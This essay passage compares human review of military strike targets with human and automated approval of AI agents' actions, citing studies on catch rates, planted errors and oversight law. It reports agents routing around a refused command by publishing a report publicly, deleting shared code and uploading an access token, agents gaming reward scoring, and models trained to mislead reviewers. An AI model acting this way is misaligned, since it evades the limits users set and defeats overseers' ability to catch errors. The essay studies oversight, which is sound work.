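Lewis reconstructed each incident and then looked for causes that many incidents shared. This method showed that drone strikes in Afghanistan harmed civilians at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft. Crews and analysts lacked training in telling civilians from fighters, and they often couldn't see who was near the target. Information also got lost between the many people involved, so a fact that would have stopped the strike didn't reach everyone. Lewis suggested letting image analysts speak on the radio, which would have let the senior analyst in the Uruzgan case contact the air controller directly.

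The military did not keep up this kind of study. Congress ordered an independent assessment, and the research organization RAND interviewed more than 80 officials and others for it. Lewis also co-wrote the resulting report, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022). It found that investigators treated each incident as a separate event, that the level of detail varied widely, and that even the people involved in a strike often never saw the results. Nobody had the job of following trends over time. McNerney called the data "a hot mess" of spreadsheets on shared drives, according to Army Times' *Pentagon's civilian casualty tracking a hot mess* (2022).

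The military often did not know about its mistakes until outsiders reported them. An internal review cited by McNerney and colleagues found that 58% of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017 came to light through reports from outside the military.

### The 2022 plan

In January 2022, after press investigations of strikes in Syria and the drone strike in Kabul, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm. The Pentagon released it that August. It contained more than 100 actions, and the department hired about 166 people to carry them out, according to Crootof.

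Some of the new staff were to study civilian life around military operations, such as where people live, when they move about and which services they depend on. McNerney and colleagues had found that intelligence staff concentrated on the enemy and had few resources left for this. At Hawija, someone in that job could have reported that displaced families were living in the industrial zone. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024) treats understanding civilian life as one of four main tasks, alongside reducing, assessing and responding to civilian harm.

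The plan also called for "red teams," groups assigned to argue against a proposal. Such a team might ask what a convoy could be doing other than preparing an attack. Its members need less courage to object than a lone analyst does, because they have orders to do so. But colleagues can easily discount an objection they know someone was assigned to make. If a red team objects as often to good targets as to bad ones, its objections don't help a commander tell them apart, and the commander would be right to ignore them.

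The plan also included guidance against confirmation bias. One practical way to follow it is to write down, before watching a target, what would suggest that it isn't hostile. This would probably help much more than a general warning to keep an open mind. In the Uruzgan case, the drone crew would have had to decide in advance whether a lack of visible weapons suggested that the men in the vehicles were hostile or that they weren't.

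The plan's shared databases would let commands learn from each other's incidents. That would help with the problem RAND described, but it would not by itself correct a wrong entry in the target database.

None of these methods seems to have a published, measured effect. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) lists advice on the civilian surroundings of targets among recent improvements in American targeting but gives no figures. The Center for Civilians in Conflict and the Stimson Center (2024) devised a useful way to track whether the Pentagon was on schedule with the plan, but it can't show whether reviewers caught more errors. Hegseth then cut most of the staff, so the methods had only a few years to produce results.

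### A second source

Requiring a second source works best if staff first write down the fact that the strike depends on (for example, that a building is an arms store), then find out how the original source learned it, and then look for someone who could have learned it another way.

The Afghan war offers some indirect evidence. Coalition operations tended to harm fewer civilians when Afghan forces took part, according to the lessons-learned study. Afghan soldiers could more easily tell whether behavior that looked suspicious to a foreigner was normal in that district. Joint operations may also have differed in other ways, though, and the study doesn't give the size of the difference in civilian harm. Local partners also need to see what they are judging, and at Khod the Afghan soldiers and police could see no more of the vehicles than the ground commander could.

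### A recorded reason

Militaries could also require approvers to write a sentence or two on why the target is lawful, which fact matters most and when someone last checked that fact. The ground commander in the Uruzgan case would have had to write that vehicles about 15 kilometers away were an imminent threat. Writing it might not have changed his mind, but anyone at Kandahar who read it could have objected.

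No public military study seems to have tested whether reviewers catch more errors when they record their reasons. The argument that recorded reasons would help the military learn from past strikes has better support. Lewis found that the most useful files on incidents in Afghanistan were formal investigations, but their main purpose was to establish blame, and different investigators asked different questions. If reviewers wrote short reasons in a standard form before anyone knew the outcome, analysts could compare strikes that went wrong with strikes that went right, which they can't do with investigation files alone.

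Recording a reason for each target would add a moderate amount of work. At two minutes each, 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours, or roughly three 12-hour shifts. In an emergency, the approver could speak the reason over a recorded radio channel.

### Planted errors

Airports have long used planted errors on a large scale. As a security officer searches X-ray images of bags, software occasionally inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb. When the officer spots something suspicious, they press a button and learn at once whether it was planted. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without the inserted image. The system records every hit and miss.

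Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed four years of baggage screening at one European airport in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The data covered 728 officers and about 1.2 million planted images, which the software inserted into 2.9% of bags. To test whether officers' scores on these images reflected how well they detected real prohibited items, the researchers compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry such items through security.

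Officers found the item in 79% of the covert tests. An officer whose score on planted images was one standard deviation above average had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item, which would raise a 79% detection rate to about 85%. Officers caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so the scores are better for comparing officers than for estimating how many weapons get through.

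Part of the gap may exist because some planted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 such images to 83 officers. About one in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Without the badly aligned images, officers at that airport would have missed an estimated 12.8% of planted items, a small increase from 11.7%.

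Planted errors can also show when people miss more. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research center, describes a study of airport officers in which detection began to decline after ten minutes when the workload was high. An armed force could use planted errors in the same way to measure how much its reviewers miss late in a shift or when they have only 20 seconds per file.

Whether planting errors makes people better at catching real ones is less clear. It should help in principle, because people tend to overlook things they rarely see, and planted errors give them practice and feedback. The airport officers' scores did rise over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the officers had become better at detecting threats or had simply come to recognize the stored images.

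A targeting headquarters would need a long time to score individual reviewers. At the airport, a score based on about 100 planted images was good enough for a first impression, but deciding whether someone needed retraining took about 214 on average. If 2.9% of files contained a planted error, a reviewer who handled 60 files a day would need about 57 days to see 100 planted errors. A headquarters could learn its overall catch rate much sooner by pooling everyone's results.

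In targeting, unlike in baggage screening, an approved fake could lead to a real attack. Staff would have to keep a separate list of planted files and block the software from assigning a weapon to any of them. Using old files in exercises is safer.

The choice of planted errors also matters. A screener can find a weapon by looking at an X-ray image, but a reviewer could not have learned from the Belgrade file that the building was an embassy. If testers plant only typing mistakes and missing forms, they will reward careful reading and not learn whether reviewers look outside the file. A better test would restore an outdated entry for a building whose present use is visible in recent images. Testers should also include files without errors, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting every file.

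Buser and colleagues also mention the risk that an officer who flags a bag and learns that it held no planted test item may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Reviewers could make the same mistake with a target file, so a headquarters should investigate a reviewer's concern before revealing whether the file was a test.

### Using AI to check AI

According to Crootof, the 2022 plan included instructions to use AI to reduce risk to civilians. The changes to Maven after the Minab strike are an example of this use. Software has an advantage as a checker because it can examine every file. Suppose ten people on 12-hour shifts have 1,000 proposals to review, or about seven minutes for each. If a second system disagrees with the first on 60 of them, reviewers who concentrate on those have two hours for each. They should still examine a random sample of the other 940, because both systems can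 be wrong about the same proposal.

How often a second system catches the first one's errors depends on what the two share. If both read the same database, the second will accept the same outdated entry. Two programs trained on the same pictures may both mistake a bus depot for a vehicle park, and two that learned from the same list of supposed militants may both flag a civil defense worker. Buying the second system from another company doesn't help if both companies used the same data. The second system is more likely to make different mistakes if it works from other evidence, such as recent images and public maps, and labels the site before it receives the first system's answer.

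An armed force can measure this. It runs both systems on sites whose real use it knows, then looks only at the sites the first system got wrong:

catch rate of the checker = 1 − share of the first system's errors that the checker also gets wrong

A checking system that mislabels 10% of all sites might mislabel 60% of those the first system mislabeled, either because those sites are hard to classify or because both systems rely on the same source. It would then catch only 40% of the first system's errors, while a buyer who saw only its overall accuracy might expect it to catch 90%.

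Reviewers could also use a language model as a red team to write the case against every target. This would take little effort, but the model can generate objections to any target, so it will produce them for valid ones too. Its objections would be more useful if each had to cite a specific fact that reviewers could check, such as a school sign in a dated photograph.

### When a check becomes paperwork

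Every measure so far adds a step, and people under pressure can complete a step without thinking. Approvers might, for example, paste the same reason into 200 files. If Lewis is right about the directives of 2007 and 2008, even an order from the top commander can leave behavior unchanged.

RAND's assessment describes a standard report that the military had introduced to judge whether each allegation of civilian harm was credible. McNerney and colleagues called the report an improvement because every allegation now got an answer. But commanders then gave less priority to full investigations, which were better at explaining why a strike had gone wrong. A second RAND study, on the battle for Raqqa in Syria, found that the Pentagon had followed its own procedures but still did too little to prevent avoidable harm, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm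 to civilians* (2022).

Extra rules can also endanger civilians. Some of the guidance in Afghanistan inadvertently removed nonlethal options that could have spared them, according to the lessons-learned study. Petraeus had reason to stop subordinates from adding restrictions, because soldiers were complaining about how their immediate superiors interpreted the rules.

This is a better argument for testing each step than for having fewer steps. A headquarters could plant the same errors in reviews with and without the recorded reason, or with and without the red team. If reviewers catch as many errors without a step, the headquarters can drop it and use the time for one that works.

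## Do the findings apply to people who approve an AI agent's actions?

Many people outside the military now spend part of each day approving or refusing actions proposed by AI agents, which are programs that can run commands, edit files or spend money on someone's behalf. Software companies can plant errors among these proposals much more easily than an armed force can, and at least one company has published the share of planted errors that reviewers caught.

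Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Anthropic suspects that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because most commands are harmless.

An experiment in the same announcement is much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, software that checks the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

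The testers would also have added little as a second check. They refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If each command had needed approval from both auto mode and a tester, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was making the case for auto mode. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a mistake, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a plausible reason for the drop, but people who click quickly may also get through more requests.

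The software also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in real work. In most of these cases, the software recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Users know what they meant and the software doesn't, but this helps only if they read the request. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

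### Approvers who did better

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. They each spent about 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision.

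Some people may have wanted the insurance, so this is not quite a catch rate. About a third of this group approved the insurance, and about a third approved a $25 airport lounge pass. Another 35 people first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask, and when it asked about an unrequested action, they approved the action two-thirds of the time. Yan recruited some of these 35 people separately, so the groups may have differed from the start.

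In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information helps reviewers. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can find the problem only by learning how the agent made the file.

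Eighty volunteers each judged 12 proposals, half of them harmful. Twenty people used each version of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Harmful proposals caught | Harmless proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
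| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last improvement could be due to chance, but the trend fits the targeting cases in which a reviewer needed a fact that was missing from the summary. Even the least informed volunteers caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. The two groups judged different proposals, and half of those the volunteers saw were harmful, while each of Anthropic's testers saw only one harmful proposal in a whole session. Real users encounter harmful proposals at a rate closer to the testers'.

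### Reviewing AI-written code

Programmers usually submit a finished change as a "pull request," which colleagues can discuss before accepting. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that project owners accepted 69.3% of 7,156 pull requests from AI agents. The sample included only pull requests on which someone other than the creator had commented or left a review, so the result doesn't show that project owners were stricter than the people approving single commands.

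Reviewers who read code carefully can still miss errors. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, 2026), 86 programmers reviewed AI-written assertions, which state what should be true at some point in a program. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident about both. In 14 coding sessions described in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. One noticed that any user could edit another user's profile, and the other asked the AI whether anything else was wrong.

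The amount of code is also growing faster than the time to read it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says that code output per engineer at the company tripled in a year and that reviewers only skimmed many changes. Since Anthropic added AI reviewers, the share of changes with substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. A person still has to approve each change. The increase in comments probably means that reviewers find more errors, but the company doesn't report how many they miss.

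*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The median gap in review rate between these and AI-written changes was eight percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally, so a few prolific people may account for it. The review rate was below 30% for people who ran fleets of agents.

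### How do the two settings compare?

| | Proposed strike | Agent's proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Can exceed 1,000 a day for a whole command | Dozens or hundreds a day for one user |
| Can someone undo it? | No | Often for file edits, sometimes for payments, not for leaked data |
| Can a test show that it is right? | Rarely before the strike | Often for code, but only for what the test covers |
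| Can the reviewer see the underlying data? | Often not | Usually, but the request may not show it |
| Who bears the cost of delay? | Troops and commanders, sometimes civilians | Mostly the reviewer |

The findings about information should also apply to people who approve an agent's actions, though the problem is easier to fix. The Dutch officers who approved the Hawija strike couldn't see much of the American intelligence, while a programmer can normally open the file that an agent wants to run. Many don't, and the request may give them no reason to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run.

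The same study examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking permission. Like military investigations, these reports begin with a failure, so they can't show how often review works. But they describe behavior like that in the self-defense strikes in Syria, where people avoided a slow check by using a category that required a lighter one. Anthropic says a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that skips permission requests.

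Users understandably do this because they are the ones who have to wait. Employers may also discourage slow review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which reviewers who were shown AI-written corrections spent 5.5% longer on each change, because they felt responsible for checking the corrections too. The company treated the extra time as a problem and solved it by hiding the corrections from reviewers unless they chose to look.

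Warnings can also get lost between agents, much as they did between the analysts and the ground commander in Uruzgan. Anthropic explains that when one agent delegates part of a job to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user. An action that the first agent came up with on its own can then appear fully authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the delegated task before the second agent receives it.

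Refusing a command may not stop an agent from getting the same result another way, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, asks what "deny" means when an agent can do this. At Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public site instead. A user who refuses a command should therefore also say which outcome is unacceptable.

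The findings about urgency and rank seem less likely to apply. An agent can usually wait an hour without anyone getting hurt, and a user who refuses a command does not have to contradict a superior officer. But Anthropic's testers could refuse freely and still approved most of the dangerous commands, so being free to refuse did not by itself make them careful.

People can also review an action after it happens if it can be undone. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside a project without a check, because the user can inspect the changes afterward and restore an older version. This works only if someone reviews the changes before a mistake spreads. Anthropic has logged incidents in which one agent deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

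Users may also do more good by reviewing an agent's plan than by reviewing each command. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. They probably reject some of those plans because they want a different design, not because they found a mistake. But military lawyers describe a similar pattern in their own work. They say they change proposals early and seldom need to refuse them at the end. A plan doesn't include dangerous commands that the agent adds later, so someone or something still has to check the commands.

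### What if approvals also train the model?

Developers often train language models on people's judgments of the models' output. If reviewers approve a convincing error, training can reward the model for producing more errors like it. Reviewing then becomes harder, even though the reviewers' skill hasn't changed.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 proposals, of which 800 are correct, 100 are obviously wrong and 100 are wrong but convincing. Reviewers approve all the correct proposals and catch 80% of the obvious errors and 20% of the convincing ones. Each round of training then makes each kind of proposal more or less common in proportion to how often reviewers approved it.

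| | Wrong share of proposals | Convincing share of the errors | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| After one round | 11% | 80% | 32% |
| After two rounds | 8% | 94% | 24% |

In this example the model improves, because reviewers approve right answers most often. But the catch rate falls by more than half, so a company that had measured it only before training would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. The outcome would be worse on tasks so hard that the model could rarely find a right answer, because a convincing error would then be its best way to get approval.

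The coding company Cursor has described something similar in a product that people were using. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor trains its agent on users' responses, sometimes releasing a new version within five hours. The company had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to avoid a penalty by issuing broken commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the agent was editing less. In both cases the agent exploited the scoring rules more than users' judgment, and the behavior was visible in the company's data, but a convincing error that users approve would be harder to notice.

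The best-known experiment on models that mislead reviewers is older and disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models against automated stand-ins for human approval. For programming tasks, the stand-in approved any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. They approved 29.6% of the original model's wrong programs and 47.9% of the trained model's. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, which were harder to read and no more likely to be correct.

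Wen and colleagues found similar increases on questions about long stories, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, identified serious flaws in that experiment. The training software had cut the stories so short that the model usually couldn't work out the answer, and the program that scored its answers hadn't received the story. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and used a newer model, accuracy rose during training instead of falling. Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the story from the scoring program to imitate real reviewers, who often lack time to check a long source.

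The criticism is persuasive but limited, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with people. They found that the software had also cut short about 30% of the programming problems, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. The programming figures are therefore the better evidence, though ten students and one small model can't show how large the effect is in current systems.

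Later work suggests that the timing of feedback matters. In *RLHS* (2025), training on immediate ratings made simulated shopping assistants more satisfying but less useful, partly because they falsely claimed that products met the buyer's needs. Ratings that accounted for what happened after the purchase greatly reduced the problem. A company training a coding agent could likewise reward a change only after it had run for a month without faults. Training would be slower but would rely less on what a reviewer happened to notice.

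### What does the law require?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no minimum review time or minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

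For systems that identify people remotely, such as by face, Article 14 generally requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check adds less if both people compare the same blurred photographs.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover Maven. An ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk, but an agent that screened job applicants would.

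Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that such duties work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require. Requiring oversight can then legitimize a flawed system, because officials feel safe adopting it and can blame the person overseeing it when it fails. Green wanted agencies to show that an algorithm was appropriate and that the proposed oversight worked before they used the algorithm.

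Anthropic's 13.6% supports Green's doubts about what people can do, and the Pentagon's statement that humans decide on every strike is the kind of reassurance he warned about. But Hossain and colleagues' results partly counter those doubts. Their volunteers caught 45% of harmful proposals with one screen and 76% with another, so when reviewers do poorly, it may make sense to change the screen before giving up on them. Dropping the legal duty would also leave flawed systems in use, some of them with no check at all.

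Green's demand for evidence remains valid despite this reply, and companies could meet it fairly cheaply. A regulator could treat oversight as effective only if reviewers caught a stated share of planted errors, under their normal workload and with errors as rare as in real use. Software might sometimes do better than people on such a test, as it did on Anthropic's.
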